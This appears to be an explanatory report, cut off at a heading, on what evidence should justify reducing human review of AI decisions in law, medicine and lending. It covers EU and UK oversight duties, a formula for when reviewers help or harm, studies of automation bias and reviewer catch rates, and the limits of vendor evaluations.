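# Evidence standards for claims that human oversight of AI can be reduced

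## What human-oversight duties require and how they can be relaxed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override and stop an AI system. Human review is narrower and means that a person checks individual outputs before or after they take effect. AI and data protection laws require oversight or review for many important decisions, such as those about credit and jobs. Review takes time and money, and some companies that sell AI systems present test results to argue that their customers can manage with less of it. Whether such results are good enough depends first on what the law requires. The law does not always require a check of every case, but in some places it requires much more than a person's presence.

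Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide personal loan applications, and the system would refuse one applicant. The bank could have that refusal reviewed in several ways.

| Level of review | What happens to the refusal |
|---|---|
| Pre-decision review | A loan officer looks at every application, and the refusal goes out only if the officer confirms it. |
| Review of flagged cases only | The refusal goes out unless some rule (a low confidence score, an unusual income) sends the file to an officer first. |
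| Sampled review | An officer checks a chosen share of decisions. If the share is one in twenty, this refusal has a 5% chance of a second look. |
| Retrospective review | The refusal takes effect at once. An officer may look at it later, after a complaint or in an audit, and can reopen it. |
| None | Nobody looks at individual decisions. |

Banks can combine these levels of oversight, but they can get each one wrong in a different way. Review of flagged cases, for example, will miss a wrong refusal if the system made it with high confidence and so did not flag it. Retrospective review is worth much less when a decision cannot be reversed. A bank can reopen a refused loan a month later, with some harm to the applicant, but a pharmacy cannot take back repeat medication that the patient has already swallowed. Legislators sometimes choose the level of oversight themselves. Under Article 20 of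 the EU's Digital Services Act, as Verfassungsblog (2025) describes it, an online platform may let software make the first decision to remove a post, with "appropriately qualified staff" involved only afterwards.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. Broadly, a system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers areas including credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement, or if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the loan example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

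Article 14, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, is mainly a duty of design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. A provider can build them into the system, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

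- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act defines as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output";
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

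These abilities let the overseer depart from the system in any particular situation, but they don't create a duty to look at every output. Article 14(5) supports this reading because it explicitly requires a check of every case for remote biometric identification, meaning systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. A deployer may take no action on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The drafters required this because a wrong match could have serious consequences for the person concerned, according to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The paragraph imposes this check "in addition" to the ordinary measures. The drafters would have had little reason to spell out the whole verification if they thought Article 14 already required a person to check every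 output, although the paragraph could be read as adding only the second person. The check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

Baum and Laux (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* by asking what causal role the person plays. The officer is a gate if a refusal cannot go out without their approval, and a switch if it goes out by default but they can stop it. These are adjacent levels on a well-known scale of automation (at level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto), but Baum and Laux think they differ in kind. On their account, oversight in the sense of Article 14 belongs with the switch. An overseer is someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor the system and to step in where that would substantially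 reduce risk, and need not take part in every decision. A clerk who approves every refusal, as required, without reading the file is a gate but not an overseer.

Baum and Laux's scheme carries only the weight of a good argument, because they do not offer it as a commentary on the Act's terms. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how Articles 14 and 26 apply, which could leave less room for interpretation.

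A switch is useful only if someone can reach it in time. Baum and Laux distinguish oversight in real time, oversight after a delay, and oversight through limits that people set in advance, such as a cap on the size of loan the system may decide. Only real-time oversight can change the current decision, while a weekly audit can change only how the system behaves afterwards. If the bank holds a day's refusals until an officer has reviewed them, that still counts as real time in their scheme, because the officer can stop each refusal before it takes effect.

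For the loan, review after the event and an easy way to reopen the file might well be commensurate with the risk. For an AI system that renews prescriptions for a dangerous drug, a check before the pharmacy dispenses could be the only measure that prevents the harm. If so, and if the Act classes the system as high-risk, Article 14(3) would seem to require review of every case, even though Article 14 contains no general rule requiring this.

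It is hard to tell from outside whether a deployer has met such a standard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) calls Article 14 a capability standard and notes that a regulator or client can observe only procedure, namely that the deployer assigned someone and that the person had training. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which stands to gain if verification is difficult, but the observation is fair. Somebody therefore has to measure what reviewers actually catch.

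The text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page also sets duties for deployers. They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. They must also inform people that a high-risk system is making, or helping to make, decisions about them. A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law counts as having met the monitoring duty.

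Article 26 requires a deployer to use the system in accordance with the provider's instructions. The deployer's freedom to organise its own staff is for carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. If the instructions for the loan system state that an officer confirms each refusal, a bank that drops this step would breach Article 26, even though Article 14 does not require the step. A duty to check every case can therefore come from the provider's instructions, and a provider that wants to sell its system as needing less review has to change those instructions and take responsibility for the change.

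None of these duties applies yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

The treatment of existing systems may matter more in practice than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start to apply is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The same rule covers further units of the same type and model. A bank could therefore keep using a loan system from early 2027 for years without any Article 14 duty applying to it. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

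### Meaningful involvement in data protection law

Until then, an older rule governs the loan refusal in the EU. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Whether it applies therefore depends on what counts as human involvement. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes guidelines from European data protection authorities, which state that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice held in its *SCHUFA* judgment that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, so the organisation that produces the score may also be covered.

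The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its rules on solely automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines these as decisions with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The larger change is to the rules for such decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime that relies on safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. The safeguards, listed in the new Article 22C, include letting the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A British bank may now refuse a loan without human involvement, provided that these safeguards are in place and that the decision does not rest on specially protected data such as health records, for which tighter restrictions remain.

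The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has shown how the test works in recruitment. In its *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it is applied, with the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers the ICO engaged with believed they passed because their hiring managers looked at the scores and picked the candidates, but the evidence indicated otherwise. In one case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though a manager clicked the button. It also rejects the argument that human involvement in designing the scoring model is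 enough, because that work happens long before anyone decides about a particular candidate.

The ICO tests each decision separately for meaningful human involvement, which must come before the decision takes effect. One hiring round can therefore include meaningful involvement for the candidates who scored well and none for the rest. If the bank reviews only flagged applications, it might satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, provided someone has real power to intervene in the others, but every unflagged refusal remains solely automated under data protection law. The same applies to decisions that are left out of a sample or reviewed only after they take effect. Such decisions are lawful in the UK with safeguards, and the ICO lets employers choose between putting meaningful involvement into every decision and applying the safeguards.

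Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took up the same point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. The committee found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough", in a passage that Crick (2026) quotes and discusses in *Human rights in the loop*. The committee says a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds a condition from engineering, which is that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The loan officer with ninety seconds per file and a throughput target would probably not meet Crick's condition, even if fully informed.

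The committee's findings are recommendations and do not change the law. The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

### When removing a reviewer changes the legal class

Under British data protection law, taking a person out of a decision can move it into a different legal category with its own duties. Article 6(3) of the AI Act works similarly. A system for one of the uses in Annex III is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists these as performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a completed human activity, detecting patterns in decision-making without replacing human assessment, and doing preparatory work for an assessment.

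Several of these conditions can be met only if a person makes the assessment. Suppose a school uses software to compare a teacher's finished marks with the teacher's earlier ones and flag anomalies. The provider may be able to claim the exemption, because the software only checks an assessment the teacher has already made. If the school instead stops having teachers mark the papers and lets the software set the grades, the software replaces the human assessment. The exemption then no longer applies, and the system is high-risk and subject to Article 14 and the other high-risk requirements. The school also takes on obligations it did not have before. If the provider never intended the software to be used this way, there is also a question of who is responsible for the new use.

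Adding a person to the decision process does not reliably take an AI system out of the high-risk class. On Bauer's reading, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, make explicit that it cannot do so unless the person can in fact overturn the system's output. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants all four conditions interpreted narrowly. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, though a company that ignores them takes a risk.

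Article 6(3) does not help the bank, because an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. A commentator in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* said this matters enormously for credit decisions and hiring. A system that scores loan applicants from their personal data is high-risk whether or not a loan officer is involved.

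### Four lawful routes to less review

An organisation can lawfully reduce human review in four ways, which differ in who decides and who has to prove what.

A company can reduce oversight by reading its duty narrowly. For example, the bank's lawyers conclude that Article 14 requires a power to override but not a check of each case, and the bank moves from reviewing every case before a decision to reviewing only flagged cases. Or a provider decides that its system meets an Article 6(3) condition. The company makes the decision itself, and a regulator or court reviews it only afterwards, if at all. On paper, the company carries the burden of proof. A provider of a high-risk system must show in its technical documentation that the system complies. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database and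 hand over the assessment if an authority asks. In practice, an authority has to find the case first. The ICO's work on recruitment gives reason for caution about this route, because most of the employers had classified their own processes as decision support and the evidence suggested otherwise.

**Product approval.** A provider can openly ask for less human review by seeking approval for a product whose intended use does not include that review. This is the usual path for medical software. A regulator decides or, in the EU, often a notified body, which is a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. The provider has to show that the product is safe for its described use before the first customer depends on it. For high-risk AI in most regulated products, the AI Act makes the Article 14 requirements part of that assessment. The loan system does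 not face an outside assessment, because among Annex III systems the Act currently requires one only for biometric systems.

The 2026 amendments also let the Commission limit specific AI Act requirements, including Article 14, for products already covered by product law that gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027, and they may not lower the overall level of protection. It would therefore have to compare the legal protections, but it would not necessarily need evidence about how a particular system performs without a reviewer.

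**A waiver or sandbox.** A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited trial in which a regulator may relax some rules. Utah's trial of prescription renewals by AI relies on such a waiver. The regulator decides whether to admit the applicant and on what terms. The applicant has to make a case for entry but does not yet have to prove that human review is unnecessary, since the trial is supposed to produce that evidence.

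In an EU sandbox, providers develop and test AI systems for a limited time, under a plan they agree with the authority and with safeguards in place. Each member state must have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. Providers of Annex III systems may also test in real conditions outside a sandbox, and the 2026 amendments extended this option to AI in many regulated products. All of this testing takes place before the system reaches the market, so a provider that has run a successful trial with less review still needs one of the other routes to keep the lower level of review afterwards.

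Legislators can reduce the duty for everyone at once by amending the law, and they do not have to meet any standard of evidence to do it. The burden shifts to whoever objects. When the UK's 2025 Act was still a bill, for example, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told the parliamentary committee examining it that the reform would remove people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision used specially protected data. Parliament passed the reform. The new Article 22D also lets a minister specify by regulation that particular kinds of case do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement, so a future government could in principle declare that a quick look at a dashboard is enough.

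The EU's postponement of Article 14 also relaxes oversight duties, because for at least sixteen months it leaves in place whatever review deployers have chosen. The EU attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and to the cost of complying without them. It did not argue that AI systems had become accurate enough to need less oversight.

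## What a human reviewer adds, and how to measure it

A human reviewer corrects some of an AI system's errors and spoils some outputs that were right. Review lowers the error rate only if the corrections outnumber the spoiled outputs, and three quantities decide this. Let *e* be the AI's error rate. Let *c* be the catch rate, meaning the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects. Let *b* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. Without review the error rate is *e*. With review it is

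*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*b*

The first term is the AI errors that get past the reviewer, and the second is the new errors the reviewer introduces. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*b*.

Suppose an AI system prepares 10,000 repeat prescriptions and doctors check each one. The doctors catch 40% of the system's errors and introduce errors into 0.3% of the correct prescriptions.

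| | AI error rate 2% | AI error rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the AI makes | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the doctors correct | 80 | 20 |
| Correct outputs the doctors spoil | 29 | 30 |
| Errors after review | 149 (about 1.5%) | 60 (about 0.6%) |

The doctors are equally careful in both columns, but in the second their review makes the results worse. Review does net harm when the AI's error rate is below *b*/(*b* + *c*), which here is about 0.74%. A company that sells a very accurate system can therefore have a sound argument that review does harm, but it needs evidence about *b* and *c*, and a test of the AI alone measures only *e*.

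The formula treats *c* and *b* as constants, which they probably aren't. When a system improves, the remaining errors may be the hardest to notice, and reviewers who rarely see an error may look less closely. A catch rate measured on last year's system may be too high for this year's.

Counting errors also treats them as equally harmful. In the second column, the doctors correct 20 errors and introduce 30. If three of the 20 were dangerous drug interactions, each as harmful as 50 ordinary errors, the doctors would have removed harm worth 167 ordinary errors (3 × 50 + 17) and added harm worth 30. Review in this column reduces total harm if the errors doctors correct are on average more than about 1.5 times as harmful as those they introduce. Weighting errors by harm can also count against review, because doctors can introduce grave errors, such as wrongly stopping a heart drug.

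Weighting errors by harm requires someone to choose the weights. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians assessed 356 of 7,545 AI-written clinic notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could cause if left uncorrected. A scale like this ranks errors, but a 4 is not necessarily twice as bad as a 2, so the weighted result can depend heavily on how one converts ratings into harm. It seems best to choose the conversion before anyone sees the results.

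### How many errors reviewers catch

In 2025 Biro and colleagues ran an experiment that was close to real pre-decision review. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the drafts before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. The average physician missed two-thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four. Epocrates reports that between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts were left unedited. 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

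Programmers who supervise coding agents do about as well. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers were given six tasks each. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect, and the instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The average catch rate hides wide variation, from 8% to 75% between tasks and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though those two groups had only six and seven people.

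In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted 26 errors in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. Twelve experts disagreed with the planted scores 44% of the time. They noticed 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off, so reviewers may be better at catching large errors than the 44% average suggests. But the experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. If they had overridden the AI every time they disagreed, review would have lowered the error rate only for an AI that was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

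People are not much better at checking other people's work than at checking AI's. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one trial in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of ten major errors in a paper, and another in which 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine. A low catch rate therefore does not prove that AI has made reviewers complacent.

Experiments on automation bias can measure what a reviewer adds by varying whether the AI's advice is correct. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers,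 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The system was simulated, and its 30% error rate is probably far above that of any product on sale, so the exact figures don't transfer to practice.

Training doesn't eliminate automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% did. Half of the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the group whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the bias.

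The gap in that trial also combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Comparing bad advice with no advice isolates the harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Bauer cites an experiment with 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. In the pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts who had first made their own estimates switched to the AI's side of a clinical threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. Time pressure did not make the bad switches more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

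Review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a survey of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A likely reason is that the clinician heard what the patient said, whereas a radiologist can check a wrong suggestion only against their own reading. The research on health professionals fits this explanation, since people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But reviewers of clinical notes still have trouble with omissions, because they have to notice something that isn't there.

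*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* also reports some reassuring evidence from a trial in real clinics. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many wrong suggestions the physicians would have caught.

### Comparing the reviewer with the AI alone

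A hospital that already uses an AI system and is deciding whether to keep having doctors check its output should compare doctors using the AI with the AI alone. Studies often report only how doctors with the AI compare with doctors without it, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt the system.

The difference can reverse the conclusion. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, first unaided and then after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. The AI's advice led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers, but they also abandoned 23 right ones. This result clearly supports adopting the AI system.

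The same counts give the second comparison. The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so *e* is 12.5%. The physicians' final answer was right in 31 of those 92, so *c* is about 34%. Their final answer was wrong in 67 of the 644 decisions where the AI was right, so *b* is about 10%. The physicians' error rate was therefore 17.4%, compared with 12.5% if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

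This is not a fair estimate of what a reviewer does in a clinic, because the physicians answered multiple-choice questions and could not examine anyone. In 61 of the 67 cases, they had committed to a wrong answer before they saw the AI's, and they did not switch to the right one. Someone who only looks for mistakes in a finished output might spoil far fewer correct answers. But the example shows that *b* can matter more than *c*, and that a study can report a large benefit from human-AI collaboration while its data favour the AI alone.

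*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 diagnostic trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the group without access. In the diagnostic trials from 2025 and 2026 that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, physicians with AI did beat physicians without it, but still did not reliably beat the AI alone.

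*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined over 100 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them helped where people were better than the AI and hurt performance where the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update covering only generative AI, draws on 420 papers and finds much the same. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The 0.35 figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone.

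These averages are a reason not to assume that a reviewer helps, but results varied so much between experiments that they are not a reliable estimate of a reviewer's effect in any particular workflow.

Most of the studies also looked at people who used AI to help with a task, rather than people who approved or rejected finished outputs. The averages do not account for how serious the errors were.

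### Planted errors and override rates

An organisation can measure its own reviewers' catch rate by placing known errors in their ordinary queue:

1. Collect errors that the system has really made, including omissions, and sort them by type and severity.
2. Insert them among live cases so that they look like any other output, with a hold that stops a missed one from taking effect.
3. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer both notices it and corrects it properly.
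4. Track outputs that are known to be right as well, and count how many the reviewer spoils.

If reviewers correct 40 of 100 planted errors, the estimate of *c* is 40%. Estimating *b* in the fourth step takes many more cases, because if *b* is 0.3%, reviewers will spoil only about three of every thousand correct outputs.

The result of a test like this depends on which errors it includes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, so a test without errors of this kind would have made the reviewers look better than they were. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers. Tests of human reviewers can have the same limitations.

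The number and timing of planted errors matter too. In the experiment with patient messages, 22% of the drafts were wrong. Reviewers who see errors that often are presumably more alert than those who see one in 200 cases, so real catch rates may be lower than experimental ones. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that alertness may fade quickly. The second figure comes from six people and could easily be far off, but it is still a reason to space planted errors far apart.

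Many organisations have no such test and look instead at the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the AI is right nearly all the time or that the reviewers aren't looking. Suppose the log shows that doctors changed 50 of 10,000 prescriptions. They could have corrected 50 of the system's 60 errors, leaving ten, or 50 of its 1,000 errors, leaving 950. They could also be like the doctors in the second column of the table, who made 50 changes, 30 of them mistakes.

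Review times give a little evidence of whether reviewers catch errors. The programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A doctor who approves prescriptions in two seconds each is not reading them, but a longer time doesn't prove that the doctor would catch an error. To interpret an override log properly, an organisation needs to plant errors or have independent experts re-examine a random sample of cases, including those the reviewers approved.

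### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that weak review can be worse than useless. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. His first objection is that the evidence supports none of these approaches, because people follow wrong advice and often override good advice. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, usually with bad results.

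His second objection concerns the requirement's effect on public debate. When people have good reason to distrust an algorithm, an agency that wants to use it replies that a human will make the final decision, which makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. The human then fails to catch its errors, and when somebody is harmed, the agency and the vendor blame the human. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

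Green finds a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that predicts reoffending as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and if scores can change sentences, the court was relying on judges to notice when a score is wrong.

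Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) add in *Humanwashing* that a nominal reviewer can deprive people of the GDPR's safeguards for solely automated decisions, a loss that tests of meaningful involvement are meant to prevent.

Green's first objection seems too strong if it means that reviewers add nothing. Doctors who catch 40% of errors are unreliable, but in the first column of the table they still reduce the total number of errors by a quarter. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. His second objection holds even if reviewers are useful, as long as officials believe that reviewers catch nearly everything when they actually catch a third. Publishing the catch rate would make that belief much harder to sustain.

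Green doesn't establish what agencies would have done without the promise of oversight. Some might have dropped the algorithm, but others might have used it with no reviewer, and in those cases the oversight requirement did not legitimise anything that would otherwise have been stopped.

### Whether to remove weak review or repair it

Some people conclude from this evidence that organisations should stop paying for a check that doesn't work, while others conclude that they should make it work.

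A low catch rate is not enough to justify removing human review. Suppose the doctors catch 10% of errors and spoil 0.1% of correct outputs. With an AI error rate of 2%, they correct 20 errors in 10,000 prescriptions and introduce about ten. Review still lowers the error rate, although 10,000 checks is a lot of work for a net reduction of about ten errors.

Whether human review is worth the work depends on how much harm an error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example where a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. If the check finds every error, it saves more time than it takes when more than 4.5% of drafts are defective (27 minutes divided by 600). If it found only 40% of errors, the threshold would be about 11%, and higher still if the check spoiled any outputs. For an error that could kill someone, the threshold would be far lower. The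 case for removing review can be strong where errors do little harm and checks are slow, and it is weakest where errors are rare but grave.

Green rejects the first conclusion as a general answer. He thinks governments may leave a decision mainly or wholly to an algorithm if the decision needs little discretion and rigorous, transparent tests have shown the algorithm to be trustworthy. Otherwise, he wants an agency to justify the algorithm publicly before adopting it, with experiments showing that people can oversee it effectively. The agency therefore bears the burden of proof whether or not it relies on a human reviewer.

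Attempts to improve human review have had mixed results. Short training packages improved peer reviewers' results only modestly. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface that spelled out an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Citations can even make review worse. When the physicians in the dermatology study had the right answer and the AI had a wrong one, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did.

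Other changes look more promising. The programmers' catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their first solutions did, although practice may explain some of that. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a correlation across experiments, not a test of the change. Green mentions evidence that people do better if they must reach a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's suggestion. Litvak's result suggests that adding AI checkers that miss different errors could help, at least for errors planted in a text.

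An organisation can find out whether a particular repair works by planting errors and measuring *c* and *b* before and after it. Reviewers' catch rates depend partly on conditions that the deployer controls, such as the time allowed per case. If a bank gives its loan officers ninety seconds per file and they catch few errors, it has shown only that hurried review is weak. Before using that catch rate as a reason to drop the check, the bank should at least test whether review with enough time is also weak, or show that the extra time would cost more than it is worth.

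### What error rates leave out

Even perfect measurements of *e*, *c* and *b* would miss some of what a reviewer does, such as providing accountability. A doctor who signs a prescription is answerable for it, and removing the doctor can leave a patient with nobody to hold responsible. Green warns against putting too much weight on this, because a reviewer with little time and no say over the system is more of a scapegoat than a responsible decision-maker. An organisation that removes review could make responsibility clearer if a senior person accepts it for the system's errors. If nobody does, the organisation has lost accountability in exchange for a lower error rate, and the error rate doesn't reflect that loss.

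People also need someone to appeal to. A loan applicant may be able to explain that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake, which the system could not have detected from the file. Being heard matters to many people even if the decision stays the same. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey give people a right to human intervention after an automated decision. This leaves the burden of requesting a review on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know they can ask or won't have the means to.

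The reviewer's last function is to give early notice of new kinds of failure. People can only plant kinds of errors they already know about. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before deployment cannot identify every way an AI agent may fail, because developers build agents to handle situations that nobody has specified in advance. Suppose an update causes the prescription system to misread one manufacturer's dosage labels. The formula credits the doctor who first notices the problem with one corrected error. But if the doctor also reports it and someone stops the system, this prevents all later errors of the same kind.

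The more prescriptions doctors check, the sooner they are likely to notice a fault. If a fault produces ten wrong prescriptions a day and doctors check all of them with a catch rate of 40%, they will probably notice it on the first day. If they check a random 5%, they will catch one wrong prescription every five days on average, by which time about 50 patients will have received the wrong dose. Both estimates assume that doctors have an independent chance of noticing each wrong prescription they check. But a doctor who doesn't recognise the fault the first time may well miss it every time, so even full review could take much longer to reveal it.

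## What vendor evaluations show and what they leave out

A vendor evaluation is a test that the seller of an AI system runs or pays for. It typically measures how often the system is wrong, but not how many of those errors reviewers would have corrected or how many correct outputs they would have made wrong. Vendors who want customers to review less then have to argue that because the system did well on a test, and at least as well as professionals, professionals no longer need to check it.

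Suppose a company tests its AI prescription-renewal system on 500 past requests. (This is a realistic number, since Doctronic, the company in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, has a 500-case study.) The system reaches the same decision as the patient's doctor in 97% of the requests, while a second doctor agrees with the first in only 95%. The company therefore tells clinics that they can stop checking the system's decisions. Each step of this argument depends on an assumption that the test did not establish.

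| Step | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The system agreed with doctors in 97% of cases, so it was right in about 97%. | The doctors' decisions were right. |
| It was right in 97% of test cases, so it will be right in 97% of real ones. | The test cases resemble real ones and were new to the system. Clinics get the version that the company tested, and it behaves the same way outside a test. |
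| It beat the second doctor's 95%, so it is at least as safe as a doctor. | Its errors do no more harm than a doctor's. |
| It is as safe as a doctor, so nobody needs to check it. | A doctor's check would not prevent enough harm to be worth the work. |

### Agreement and accuracy

The first premise concerns the reference standard, the independent measure of the right answer that testers score a system against. Here the company used doctors' decisions. If those doctors were wrong in 5% of cases and the system disagreed with them in 3%, the system's error rate could be anywhere from 2%, if the system was right in every disagreement, to 8%, if the doctors were. This kind of test counts the system as right when it repeats a doctor's mistake and wrong when it corrects one, so it can also be unfair to the vendor.

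A better standard is independent of the people whose work the AI would take over, such as a later laboratory result or the judgment of experts who see neither the doctor's decision nor the system's. For some conditions, though, even experts disagree about what counts as a case.

### Epic's sepsis model

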